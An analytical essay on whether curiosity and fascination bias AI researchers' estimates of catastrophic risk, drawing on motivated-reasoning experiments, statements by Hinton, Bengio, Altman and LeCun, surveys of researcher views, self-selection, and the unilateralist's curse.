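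An AI researcher judging the risks of her work presumably wants to conclude that she may carry on with it. She could want this because she loves the problem or because she has spent twenty years becoming an AI researcher, and it is not obvious which motive would bias her. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, point out that psychologists disagree about what triggers motivated reasoning. Some count simple enjoyment of an activity as a trigger, while others hold that enjoyment matters only so far as it is part of a person's idea of who she is. A coffee drinker, for example, may reject bad news about coffee because she enjoys drinking it or because she thinks of herself as a coffee drinker. If identity is the main source of the bias, an AI researcher who has grown bored with the subject could be just as biased as a fascinated one, and it would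 be a mistake to blame curiosity. Some studies have found similar biases in abstract learning tasks unrelated to anyone's identity, but it is unclear whether the same mechanism is responsible.

Kunda recounts that critics in the 1970s objected that every supposed case of motivated reasoning could result from different prior beliefs. The caffeine experiment addresses this objection fairly well by comparing women with men. A comparison group for AI researchers is much harder to find, because people outside the field differ from them in what they know as well as in what they want.

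### An illustration with odds

A moderate bias can make a large practical difference if somebody has to act on the estimate. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company has promised to stop any training run with a 5 percent or greater chance of causing a catastrophe. A fair estimate for one run is 10 percent, so the company should stop it. But the researcher who makes the estimate is fascinated by the project, and her fascination cuts the odds she assigns to a catastrophe to a third of what they should be. Her estimate is therefore about 3.6 percent, which is below the threshold for stopping the run.

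A chance of 10 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 9. A third of those odds is 1 to 27, or one chance in 28:

1 ÷ (1 + 27) ≈ 0.036

So she reports a risk of about 3.6 percent, and the run goes ahead. She has not lied, and as far as anyone at the company can tell, it has kept its promise.

Her bias can build up from several small errors. Suppose she has three separate reasons to worry, each of which should multiply the odds by some factor, and each time she uses only 70 percent of that factor. Her final odds will be about a third of what they should be (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343). A colleague who checked any one of these judgements might find it slightly optimistic and let it pass.

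The same bias would matter less with other estimates. Ines's estimate of 15 percent would fall to about 5.6 percent, which is still over the limit. A fair estimate of 1 percent would also fall, but the company would have allowed that run anyway. If the researcher had only halved the odds, she would have reported about 5.3 percent and the company would have stopped the run. The experiments on affect and motivated reasoning give no reason to assume that fascination cuts the odds to a third rather than a half, so they can't show that it has ever let through a real project that such a limit should have stopped.

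### When the danger does not come to mind

Someone absorbed in a problem may give a fair estimate of its dangers when asked, and then go back to work without taking that estimate into account.

One of Hsee and Ruan's experiments comes close to this. People online could choose whether to uncover pictures of unpleasant insects, such as cockroaches and centipedes. Half of the participants saw the insect's name and the other half saw only a question mark, according to Yagi and colleagues (2023). More people looked when they did not know what was underneath. The Association for Psychological Science reports that participants who first had to predict how they would feel about their choice uncovered fewer pictures and were happier afterwards.

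These people presumably already knew that they would not enjoy the pictures of cockroaches, and being asked to predict their feelings made them use that knowledge. If so, curiosity had affected their behaviour without giving them a false belief. It is also possible that the question made them suspect that the experimenters disapproved of looking.

*The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information* (Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes curiosity, defined there as a desire to answer questions that have captured one's attention, from a desire to dwell on good news and ignore bad news. Either could keep a researcher from thinking about the danger. The design might take up all her attention, or she might avoid thinking about a catastrophe because it horrifies her. Only the first involves fascination, but the two would look much the same to an observer.

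An experimenter can interrupt somebody who is looking at insects by asking a single question. A researcher works on a problem for months or years, which gives her far more time to become absorbed but also far more occasions for a colleague, a newspaper or a safety review to remind her of the danger. Before each large run, a company could easily require every team to write down what it expects to happen. The answers might become routine, though, and a team that had filled in the same form thirty times would probably think about it less than the experiment's participants did when they had just encountered their first covered cockroach.

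### Leaving the argument until later

In deferral, unlike absorption, the researcher has noticed the question but means to answer it only once the thing works. Oppenheimer described this order of events in 1954. It can be sensible, because most new ideas fail, and a team that debated the proper use of every idea before trying it would waste a great deal of time. But this defence fails if building the thing to see whether it works is already dangerous.

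Once the method works, the team might be better able to judge its risks, if there is still time to argue about them. If curiosity is as short-lived as Loewenstein thought, success should relieve it, and people who no longer need to know whether the method works might consider its dangers more calmly. Hans Bethe recalled that he and his colleagues at Los Alamos began to think about the moral questions only around the time of Hiroshima. This fits fairly well, though the bombing of a city would make most people think about such questions, whether or not their curiosity had been satisfied.

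Other results suggest that the team would judge worse. The students in Oregon thought technologies less risky after reading only about their benefits, and a successful run is very good news about what the method can do. The timing of a demand to justify one's judgements also seems to matter. In experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which Kunda reviews, people were less biased if they knew before they saw the evidence that they would have to defend their judgements. Learning this after seeing the evidence, but before giving their judgements, made no difference, apparently because they had already interpreted the evidence. Similarly, a team that first hears after a successful run that it must defend the system's safety may have spent months interpreting every result as progress.

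This is an inference from experiments on other subjects. One of Tetlock's used a simulated murder trial, and his participants had not built anything they hoped to keep. But the results suggest that a promise to argue later is less reliable than it seems, even from a researcher who makes it sincerely.

### Testing researchers on their own projects

None of these experiments measured whether fascination with a project lowers researchers' estimates of the risk of catastrophe. Lau and colleagues rightly asked for the estimate separately from the decision, but their participants were curious about a magic trick and could see the odds. A survey comparing fascinated AI researchers with bored ones would not be enough to show that fascination lowers these estimates, because people who already think AI is safe may be more willing to work on it.

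A better study would assign the fascinating work at random. An experimenter could give two groups of engineers the same description of a hazardous project and ask everyone to estimate the danger. One group would then spend several weeks on the project's most elegant problem while the other did tedious work for the same project, and both would estimate the danger again. A difference between the groups would show an effect even if nobody knew the true risk. The hard part would be ensuring that both groups learned the same facts, since engineers who worked on the elegant problem might lower their estimates simply because they had discovered that the system was unlikely to work.

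## What AI researchers say about their own fascination

Nobody seems to have run a study like this, so most of the evidence about what fascination does to AI researchers comes from what they say about themselves and each other. People in computing were complaining about its effects long before anyone had built an AI system that looked dangerous.

### Early critics inside computing

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), wrote in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) about engineers he called gadget worshipers, who admire machines for being faster and more accurate than people. He suspected that they also wanted to avoid responsibility for dangerous decisions by leaving them to a device that seems objective, though this motive would be harder to prove in any one case. He compared this to castaways who draw lots to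 decide whom to eat first, and to the blank cartridges that let each member of a firing squad think he may have killed nobody. This criticism is about character and has little to do with curiosity, since someone who wants to blame a machine may have no interest in the machine itself.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT who had written the early chatbot ELIZA, came closer to describing fascination. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he described dishevelled young men who sat at the computer for twenty or thirty hours at a time, and he compared them to gamblers. Weizenbaum thought that a professional programmer may work equally long hours to solve a problem, but that a compulsive programmer uses the problem mainly as an excuse to be at the computer, where he can make up all the laws and the machine will obey them. Weizenbaum relied on what he had seen around him and did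 not try to count such people. If he was right, the claim about motive is true of these programmers, but their motive was closer to a love of power than to a desire to know.

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, wrote in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000) that scientists commonly fail to understand the consequences of their inventions while they are "in the rapture of discovery". He used Los Alamos as a warning, because the physicists there kept working after Germany surrendered. He quoted Oppenheimer's belief in the value of knowledge and power, and thought people should re-examine it if the unlimited pursuit of knowledge put everyone in danger of extinction. His complaint supports the claim about judgement but is milder than Wiener's, since an absorbed scientist might see the consequences if he stopped to look. Joy wrote that he could imagine a day when he would be morally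 obliged to give up his own work on software.

### Hinton in 2015

Geoffrey Hinton's testimony is more useful than any of this because he spoke about his own motives several times over ten years, so we can compare his accounts.

In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton gave the keynote talk at a meeting on AI at the Royal Society in London. He worked for Google and was a central figure in deep learning, which trains large networks of artificial neurons on large amounts of data. Afterwards a reporter found him talking to Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who had written a book about machines that might escape human control. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), Hinton did not expect anyone to achieve AI before 2070, and said he was "in the camp that is hopeless". He thought political systems would use AI to terrorize people, and believed agencies such as the US National Security Agency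 were already trying to abuse similar technology. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, then. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but "the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet."

Hinton's statement supports the claim about motive, and a plainer one would be hard to find. He mentioned the respectable reasons, then gave what he called the truth instead. He said it in conversation just before drinks, with an awkward smile, so he may have been exaggerating. But he was still doing the work at the time and had no change of heart to explain.

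The exchange counts against the claim about judgement, at least on misuse, because Hinton had described that danger a moment earlier. He also understood the problem of control. When the reporter asked whether people could control an AI, he compared it to a child trying to control his parents, and said that less intelligent things had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. He now uses much the same argument to warn the public.

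That makes him look a bit like the invented researcher Ines. But she expects that her next experiment could end in catastrophe, whereas Hinton thought AI was at least 55 years away and predicted that governments would use it to oppress people. There was plenty of time for somebody to prevent that. Still, he expected people to suffer from what he was helping to make, and the reason he gave for continuing was his own pleasure in discovery. Of all his statements, this one most supports the claim about character.

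### "He does not say that anymore"

The reporter brings up Oppenheimer in the New Yorker article, but Hinton also made the comparison himself. The Week's *Geoffrey Hinton* repeats Hinton's paraphrase of Oppenheimer from a May 2023 New York Times report: "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it." The paraphrase leaves out the part about arguing later. The Times added that Hinton no longer said it. By then he had resigned from Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

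He also told the Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse", that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. By 2023 he was relying on one of the usual arguments he had brushed aside in 2015, though he may have believed both explanations all along. If the excuse is true, his fascination explains why he was the one who did the work, but made little difference to whether the technology exists.

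According to MIT Sloan, he had long thought computer models were less powerful than the brain. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people.

*Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023) recounts one of Hinton's stories about the switch, in which ChatGPT astonished him by explaining a joke. He had answered an interview request with the line "Fox News is an oxy moron", and then asked ChatGPT to explain it. ChatGPT said the line implied that the news was fake. When Hinton pointed out the space before "moron", it added that the line also implied the channel was addictive, like the drug OxyContin.

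Elsewhere he has traced his worry to his own research. During his last few years at Google he was trying to build AI on hardware that worked more like a brain. An ordinary AI system stores what it has learned as numbers, called weights, that give the strength of each connection between its artificial neurons, while a brain stores it in the physical connections themselves. Hinton wanted chips that would learn by changing how well they conducted electricity, an approach he called mortal computing. He told Rothman that this might cut the power needed from a megawatt to thirty watts. But nobody could copy the knowledge from one chip to another, so each would "have to go to school" and its knowledge would be lost with it.

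Hinton had to think about what ordinary digital systems can do to see what his chips would give up. People can make ten thousand copies of the same network, give each copy different data, and combine what the copies learn by sharing changes to the weights. Two people can't do this because their brains are wired differently, so they have to talk. In *Geoffrey Hinton*, a set of notes on one of his interviews, he estimates that a sentence carries a few hundred bits, while copies of a language model can exchange trillions of bits a second. "That got me scared," he said. He told the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, in a conversation The Singju Post transcribed, that the idea of digital intelligence being simply better than ours had made him nervous at the beginning of 2023.

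Curiosity seems to have led him to the worry, at least in part. He wanted to know how brains learn, tried to imitate them, and in doing so found a reason to fear the alternative. Someone who only wanted to sell a product might never have made the comparison. This counts against the view that fascination simply blinds researchers to danger.

In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Hinton said he had been slow to see a risk that other people recognized twenty years earlier. He explained that neural networks were then so primitive that it seemed silly to worry about them outsmarting people, which is a fair excuse. He gave a less comfortable explanation in the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in December 2024. He said he had always thought that superintelligence was far off and that "we could worry about it later", while the problem for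 now was just to make the machines more intelligent. Oppenheimer described the same order of work, and Hinton's account supports the claim about judgement by showing that he deferred the question of risk. Hinton also mentioned that Alan Turing had hinted at the danger in the early 1950s, so the basic argument was available for his whole career.

He came across the danger more or less by accident, through his research on learning, and he does not describe having been curious about it before then. Fascination may not be the only reason for that. In the Nobel interview he credits his success to a willingness to believe he was right when almost everyone in computer science called neural networks nonsense, and says "I'm very good at ignoring what other people say." That habit served him well for forty years, but someone who has it might also ignore warnings, whether or not he finds his work fascinating.

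### An elegant theory and an unsatisfying one

In one episode from Hinton's career, elegance may have distorted his judgement about a question of fact, though not about risk. In the 1980s he and Terrence Sejnowski developed the Boltzmann machine, a neural network whose units switch on and off partly by chance. He told the Nobel interviewer that its learning method was so elegant that "we were convinced that it had to be how the brain works". They agreed to split the money if only one of them won a Nobel Prize for it. Hinton now says that nobody knows how the brain gets the information it needs to change its connections. Scientists often treat elegance as a sign of truth, and sometimes it is, but it is even less clear why an elegant machine should be safe.

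Hinton did a great deal to develop and promote backpropagation, the method behind today's AI systems. It works out how much each connection in a neural network contributed to an error, so that the computer can adjust the connection accordingly. But Hinton told Rothman that the method was "so unsatisfying intellectually", and that unfortunately it just worked better.

Oppenheimer's phrase combines elegance with workability, but for Hinton the more elegant method was not the more workable one. If he had only cared about elegance, he would have stayed with the Boltzmann machine. He took up the less attractive method because he wanted neural networks to succeed. He was still fascinated, but probably more by whether an unpopular idea would turn out to be right than by its beauty. Critics who think AI researchers are seduced by beauty are therefore wrong about the most famous one.

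### What he says about other researchers

In August 2025, Hinton told Rogelberg that AI researchers work on problems that have caught their curiosity and don't start by asking what the future of humanity will be (*‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, 2025). He said they have "little goals", such as getting a computer to recognize things in images or generate convincing videos. He said the owners of tech companies are driven by short-term profit.

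This supports the claim about motive for the researchers, though not necessarily for their employers. It also fits the version of the claim about judgement in which researchers never think of the danger. Hinton has taught and worked with many of the leading people in AI, so his opinion is some evidence, but he may be attributing his own history to everyone else.

The University of Toronto's *In his words* (2024) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, at a press conference after he won the Nobel Prize, asked for more support for curiosity-driven research and also said that people should think about how to direct technology towards good uses.

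### Bengio looks away, and Altman looks back

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award (the highest prize in computer science) with Hinton and Yann LeCun, also began to warn about catastrophic risk in 2023. He has said on his blog and in interviews that he had heard the arguments years earlier, partly from worried students, but had ignored them because he wanted to feel good about his work. ChatGPT and thoughts of his young grandson's future made the risk harder to ignore.

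Bengio's statement is the best first-hand support for the claim about judgement, since he describes motivated reasoning in himself. But he blames a desire to think well of what he does, which a bored researcher could share. Fascination may have contributed by making the work such a large part of his life, though he doesn't quite say so.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has also used Oppenheimer, but for a different purpose. In a March 2023 New York Times profile, the reporter Cade Metz recalled Altman paraphrasing him as "Technology happens because it is possible". Oppenheimer's own remark describes a person who sees something sweet and goes ahead, whereas Altman's version leaves people out. It therefore supports none of the three claims, because if technology simply happens, its makers' motives hardly matter. It is an excuse, closer to Wiener's blank cartridges than to a confession of curiosity.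 When the film *Oppenheimer* came out that summer, Altman posted that he had hoped it would inspire children to become physicists, but that it had missed the mark. This doesn't mean he wanted more bombs, but he evidently saw scientific excitement as something to encourage.

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and his resignation letter of September 2026 is among the most recent first-hand statements. In it, he did not blame the pull of the work at either company. If fascination were the obvious explanation to him, we might expect him to have mentioned it.

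### Two views from nearby

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who has worked on AI and once did non-weapons research at Los Alamos, spoke to an audience that included many AI workers before a private screening of *Oppenheimer*. In *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'*, Nielsen (2023) recalls a party where a senior person from a well-known AI startup put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at about 50 percent. When Nielsen asked why they worked at an AI startup, they replied that "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car".

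If the person meant it, the claim about character is true of them, because they saw the danger and carried on as Ines did, but the claim about motive is false, because they did so for comfort. People do say things at parties that they would not defend later, and Nielsen calls the exchange unusually stark. He often meets people who are worried about AI and work on it anyway, and he says their justifications sometimes seem sincerely thought out but too often seem "self-serving or self-deceiving". Only self-deception would support the claim about judgement, because people can knowingly act in their own interest.

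People now justify the Manhattan Project by saying that it saved lives by ending the war, or that nuclear deterrence has worked, but Nielsen thinks these reasons played little or no part in most participants' early thinking. The same could easily be true in AI, so a researcher who looks back on why she entered the field may give reasons that she found only later.

Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar, is much harsher: he thinks the leaders of the big AI companies can no longer think morally about the consequences of their research. In *the Oppenheimer Principle revisited* (2023), he describes an ideology under which people develop whatever they can because it is technically sweet, and always imagine themselves as the controllers and never the controlled. He had coined the term "Oppenheimer Principle" eight years earlier, in an essay about the surgical reconstruction of bodies. In applying it to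 AI, he borrows the economist Thorstein Veblen's idea of "trained incapacity", which is that training people for a job can leave them unable to see what lies outside it.

Despite its name, Jacobs's principle has little to do with fascination. He argues that these people lose the capacity to think morally because of a narrow technical education and the strong incentives of their profession, and he also calls them avaricious. His main example is Altman, who said that the way to get AI right was to have people engage with it, explore it and learn how to make it safe. Jacobs takes this to mean that Altman can't imagine not building AI. But Altman may have imagined it and rejected it, and we can't tell which from one quotation. Hinton's remark in 2015 also fits Jacobs's theory badly. A man who had lost the capacity to think morally would not have predicted that governments would use his research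 to terrorize people, or smiled awkwardly when he admitted why he was doing it.

### The colleague who is not scared

LeCun rejects the premise of the comparison with Oppenheimer. "I'm not scared of A.I.," he told Rothman, and he said it would be relatively easy to design systems whose objectives agree with ours. He thinks the desire to dominate comes from testosterone and has nothing to do with intelligence. If he is right, AI is not a danger like the bomb, and researchers who love the work have no reason to feel guilty about it.

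Hinton and Bengio have spent decades on neural networks, as LeCun has, but they now disagree completely with him about the risk. LeCun once worked under Hinton as a postdoctoral researcher, and for most of their careers none of the three worried much about the danger. Nobody has measured how fascinated each of them is, but long absorption in the same problem has clearly not determined what they believe. A critic could answer that LeCun is too absorbed in AI to see the danger. Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, calls him "the anti Hinton" and argues that recent surprises from language models count against his confidence that researchers understand what they build.

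Hinton also sees limits to the comparison. In the interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he says the atomic bomb was only good for one thing, whereas AI will be magnificent in healthcare and education. This difference somewhat weakens the claim about character, because an AI researcher can point to patients her work may save. Hinton concludes, more gloomily, that people will not stop developing something so useful.

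### How far to believe them

Hinton's admission that he worked on a dangerous technology because discovery was sweet is less damaging to him than it may seem, which matters because people usually give more weight to testimony that damages the speaker. Curiosity is a fairly flattering motive. It sounds better than money, and better than ambition, which Hinton also mentions. He comes from a family of famous scientists, and he told the Nobel interviewer that he knew from an early age that he had to be a successful academic or a failure. Quoting Oppenheimer also puts him in distinguished company. Since 2023, admitting that he helped to create the danger has made his warnings more credible to the public, so his later confessions did him less harm than the early one.

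Hinton's memory of what he knew has also shifted. Sun (2025) quotes him as saying that when he was helping to develop AI he thought it would be "mainly good" and "wasn't very aware of the risks", and therefore doesn't feel guilty. In CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thought of AI safety sooner* (2024), he described guilty regret as what people feel when they knew at the time that they shouldn't be doing something. He said he had none and would do the same again in the same circumstances. This is hard to reconcile with his remarks in 2015, when he called himself hopeless and expected political terror. He might be thinking of the 1980s, when most of the ideas were new and hardly anyone expected them to work. But he was still doing the research in 2015, and what he said then is better evidence of what he knew than his later memory.

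Honest people can be wrong about their motives, even at the time. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right and only 12 percent the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned the position, and almost all denied that it could have mattered. Choosing a life's work is very different from choosing stockings, and people have decades to notice what they enjoy, so they are probably reliable when they say they love a problem. They are less reliable about whether that love kept them working on it, and less reliable still about whether it changed their estimate of a risk.

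Hinton's theory of the mind is consistent with this. He told Rothman that human memory has no boundary between making something up and telling the truth, and that telling the truth is "just making it up correctly". In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, he says that a writer who chooses a word has no idea why it came to mind, though she can make up a story afterwards that has some truth in it.

Journalists have also linked Hinton to Oppenheimer. *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man* (Confino, 2024) compares him to Prometheus and Cassandra, and to Oppenheimer, Einstein and Alfred Nobel, the inventor of dynamite. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* opens with the Oppenheimer quotation. An interviewer who already has this story in mind will ask about regret and print the answer that fits. Hinton may have absorbed the story too, since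 his cousin Joan Hinton worked as a physicist on the Manhattan Project. When several AI researchers mention Oppenheimer, we therefore can't count them as independent witnesses to the same state of mind, because some may only be repeating a famous phrase.

The researchers who have described this fascination are also few and very well known. Reporters fly to Hinton's island to ask what drove him, but very few people ask an engineer who has spent three years making training runs more efficient. Someone who found the work irresistible and never regretted it would also have little reason to bring the subject up.

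## Other explanations: self-selection, money, rivalry and belief

Perhaps most people who build AI would do the same work even if it had never fascinated them. They need salaries, their employers need revenue, and each company has reason to fear what a rival might build first. Some researchers expect enormous benefits from AI, and some think the danger is imaginary. If reasons like these explain what researchers do, we don't need curiosity to explain it. A field can also look biased even when everyone in it reasons well.

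### Who stays and who leaves

Self-selection occurs when people sort themselves into groups by what they already believe. In an invented example, 100 people are thinking of working on AI, and all have considered the danger honestly. Half put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent and half at 25 percent, so the average is 15 percent. If 40 of the more worried half choose other work, the average among the 60 who go into AI is about 8 percent. An outsider might conclude that building AI had made them complacent, though nobody has changed their mind.

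Self-selection can have a large effect on estimates of AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event at Harvard University, audience members gave an average chance of 50.5 percent that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave an average of 16.2 percent and a median of 5 percent. The two questions were worded slightly differently and asked more than two years apart, but people who attend an event about human extinction are probably more worried about it than most.

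People may sort themselves into jobs in the same way. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 replies. He asked how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of advanced AI. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. We would expect roughly this pattern if worried people choose to work on safety, but also if building AI makes people less worried or working on safety makes them more so. Only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, and Field had reached most of them through a fellowship he belonged to.

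However, many worried people have not left. Evan Hubinger is still at Anthropic. Irving, who has left both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50 percent in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), but Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, according to *Will AI kill us all* (2026). In the AI Impacts survey published in September 2026, 26 percent of respondents gave a chance of at least 25 percent, as Portfolio reports. The median had also doubled in a year, whereas a steady loss of worried people should have lowered it. But the survey would still include a researcher who moved from building AI to studying its dangers if she kept publishing at the same conferences.

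People also select themselves when they decide whether to answer a survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about their field, while critics of AI Impacts have suspected that worried people answer more often. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation did not mention risk. In the 2023 survey, respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability for the end of humanity as everyone else, 5 percent. AI Impacts is defending its own work, but this comparison makes it unlikely that a few worried enthusiasts produced the result. It also means many respondents gave an estimate after discussing the subject a few times at most.

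A study that followed the same researchers for several years could separate self-selection from bias. If self-selection explains the low estimates of risk, people who build AI should already be less worried when they start, and their estimates should not fall afterwards. If fascination distorts judgement, a researcher's estimate should fall as she becomes absorbed in the work. AI Impacts surveys a new sample each time, so its results can't show which happens.

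### The unilateralist's curse

Self-selection matters most when the people least worried about a project can go ahead without anyone else's agreement. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) described the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When several parties want only the common good, but each can act on its own judgement to take a step that affects everyone, the step will happen more often than it should, because only one party has to overrate it. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, compares this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since everybody else thought the item was worth less.

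Suppose that several AI teams are considering a project that would do more harm than good, with a true value to the world of −1 on some scale. No team knows this. Each makes an estimate that is right on average but includes a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1. A team builds the system if its estimate is above zero, which requires an error greater than +1. Each team has about a 16 percent chance of making an error that large.

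With ten teams, the project stays unbuilt only if all ten decide against it. Each does so with a probability of about 0.841, so the chance that at least one builds is

1 − 0.841¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

or 82 percent. Every team is public-spirited and eight or nine of the ten usually judge correctly, but somebody will probably build the system anyway.

If fascination adds 0.25 to every team's estimate, the probability that a single team builds the system rises from 16 to 23 percent, and the probability that at least one of ten does rises from 82 to 92 percent. Fascination therefore raises the risk much less than going from one team to ten does. Fifteen teams without the bias would be about as likely to build the system as ten fascinated ones. If the AI industry resembles this example, an outsider who sees a dangerous system get built learns very little about the character of the people who built it.

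The calculation assumes the teams make mistakes independently. AI researchers read the same papers and move between the same few companies, so they probably share many of their mistakes. If they shared all of them, ten teams would always agree, and they would be no more likely to build than one team. The real figure for ten such teams would therefore lie between 16 and 82 percent.

Fascination would raise the chance of building by a larger factor if the teams cooperated. If they pooled their estimates and built only when the average was above zero, their independent errors would mostly cancel out, and the chance of building would fall below 0.1 percent. But averaging does not remove a bias that every team shares. If fascination added 0.25 to each estimate, the chance would be about 0.9 percent, which is still small but more than ten times as high. Committees and joint reviews can therefore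 correct the errors of one overexcited team much better than the enthusiasm of a whole profession.

Bostrom and colleagues recommended a principle of conformity, under which someone who could act alone gives some weight to the judgement of others who have decided not to. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that acting without permission has mostly done good, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues admitted that history does not clearly support their principle. Past benefits are a good reason not to require permission for everything, but a weaker reason to let any one team risk a catastrophe, because the world could recover from the failures of earlier mavericks.

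The curse explains how well-meaning people could build something harmful by mistake. It does not apply to Ines, who builds her system even though she estimates that its value is negative.

### When motives come apart

As long as AI work is interesting, lucrative and competitive, different motives lead people to do the same thing. We would learn more about a researcher's motives if one of those conditions changed.

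| What moves the researcher | The problem turns dull | The pay falls | The rival gives up | She becomes sure that the danger is grave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fascination | Loses interest | Stays | Carries on | May carry on |
| Pay | Stays | Leaves | Carries on | May carry on |
| Fear of a rival | Stays | Stays | Slows down or stops | Carries on while the rival does |
| Hope of benefits | Stays | Stays | Carries on, perhaps more slowly | Stops if she expects more harm than good |

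Few people would follow one row exactly, since even a fascinated researcher has rent to pay.

The best survey of researchers' motives, *Career Preferences of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020), is rather old. It covered 254 people who had written AI-related doctoral dissertations at top American universities. Between 64 and 70 percent considered each of four things extremely important in a job: interesting technical challenges, freedom to pursue their research interests, good colleagues and professional culture, and opportunities for growth. Salary and having a positive social impact were each extremely important to about half. Respondents found academic jobs attractive in most ways except salary, and 75 percent would consider one, compared with 68 percent for a job at a large company.

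Interest in the work seems to matter somewhat more to these researchers than money does. But 61 percent of the foreign graduates working in the United States named salary and benefits among the main reasons for choosing their first job, compared with 41 percent of American citizens. Aiken and colleagues finished collecting answers in January 2020, well before ChatGPT, and only 11 percent of the people they approached replied. Some respondents may also have preferred to say they cared about technical challenges.

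Newer evidence is thinner and mixed. For four years running, interesting project work was the top reason for AI staff to join an organization in surveys by Pearl Meyer, a pay consultancy. IT Brew's *What top AI talent wants* (2025) reports that AI professionals rate job security, work–life balance and competitive pay as "very important" to their long-term satisfaction. The same person can want all of these. None of the surveys seems to have included a question about what people would do if they thought the work was dangerous, and choosing a career in AI because it is interesting is very different from risking everyone's life to satisfy curiosity.

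Profit explains some things that researchers' motives cannot, because a company decides which systems to pay for and may want revenue even if nobody on its research staff cares about money. It also has good reason to hire fascinated people, who will work hard on difficult problems. If Geoffrey Hinton is right that owners want profit while researchers follow their curiosity, profit may explain why the work exists and fascination why a particular person does it. If a company is moved only by profit, we would expect it to drop a fascinating project that has no customers, and the researchers who loved the project to try to continue it elsewhere.

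### Fear of a rival

Jacob Coxon cited rivalry as the reason people at Anthropic carry on despite understanding the danger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, offers some support for taking this explanation seriously. The experts placed competitive dynamics among the five most likely sources of the most severe harm over the next five years. This shows that they think competition is dangerous, but it doesn't measure how many researchers it motivates.

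"We have to get there first" can express different motives. Someone who fears that a careless rival will cause a catastrophe should be relieved if a careful rival wins, and should want a reliable agreement to slow down. Someone who only wants to win would be disappointed by either outcome. A person who only wants to know whether a method works would be happy to read the answer in a rival's paper, but that might not satisfy someone who wants to make it work herself.

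Germany, the original rival, gave up, but most of Joseph Rotblat's colleagues stayed at Los Alamos. Fear of Germany can't explain why they stayed, though the war with Japan might. AI companies have not faced a comparable test. A company could always find another rival to worry about, at home or abroad, so it would help to know in advance which agreement would satisfy it.

Some AI researchers would not want to slow down even if everyone else did. In the AI Impacts survey, as many respondents preferred faster progress as slower, and another 29 percent preferred the current pace, according to Portfolio. The question was about progress worldwide, so fear of falling behind does not fully explain these answers. Some respondents must expect faster progress to do more good.

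### Hoping for benefits and doubting the danger

Most AI researchers expect AI to do good. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed answers from 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024, about 4 percent of those invited. Of these, 87 percent thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced its risks, while 9 percent thought the risks were greater. Fewer than 1 percent believed AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36 percent of the British public in a separate survey.

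People with high hopes for AI often see serious danger in it too. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a study of 2,352 AI scientists in which about 41 percent saw both high risks and high benefits. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48 percent of these optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Someone with these beliefs could build AI because she thinks a large chance of curing most diseases is worth a small chance of disaster. She need not be fascinated by AI or careless about other people.

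Her hopes would explain why she builds AI, but they don't so easily explain why she builds it quickly. If waiting ten years halved the risk of extinction, most of the benefits would still arrive, and humanity would be more likely to survive to enjoy them. She could reply that people who are ill now can't wait ten years. That is a serious reason to hurry, and we might test whether it is hers by looking at which projects she chooses. If it is, she should prefer a dull medical system that works soon to a fascinating general one that may work later.

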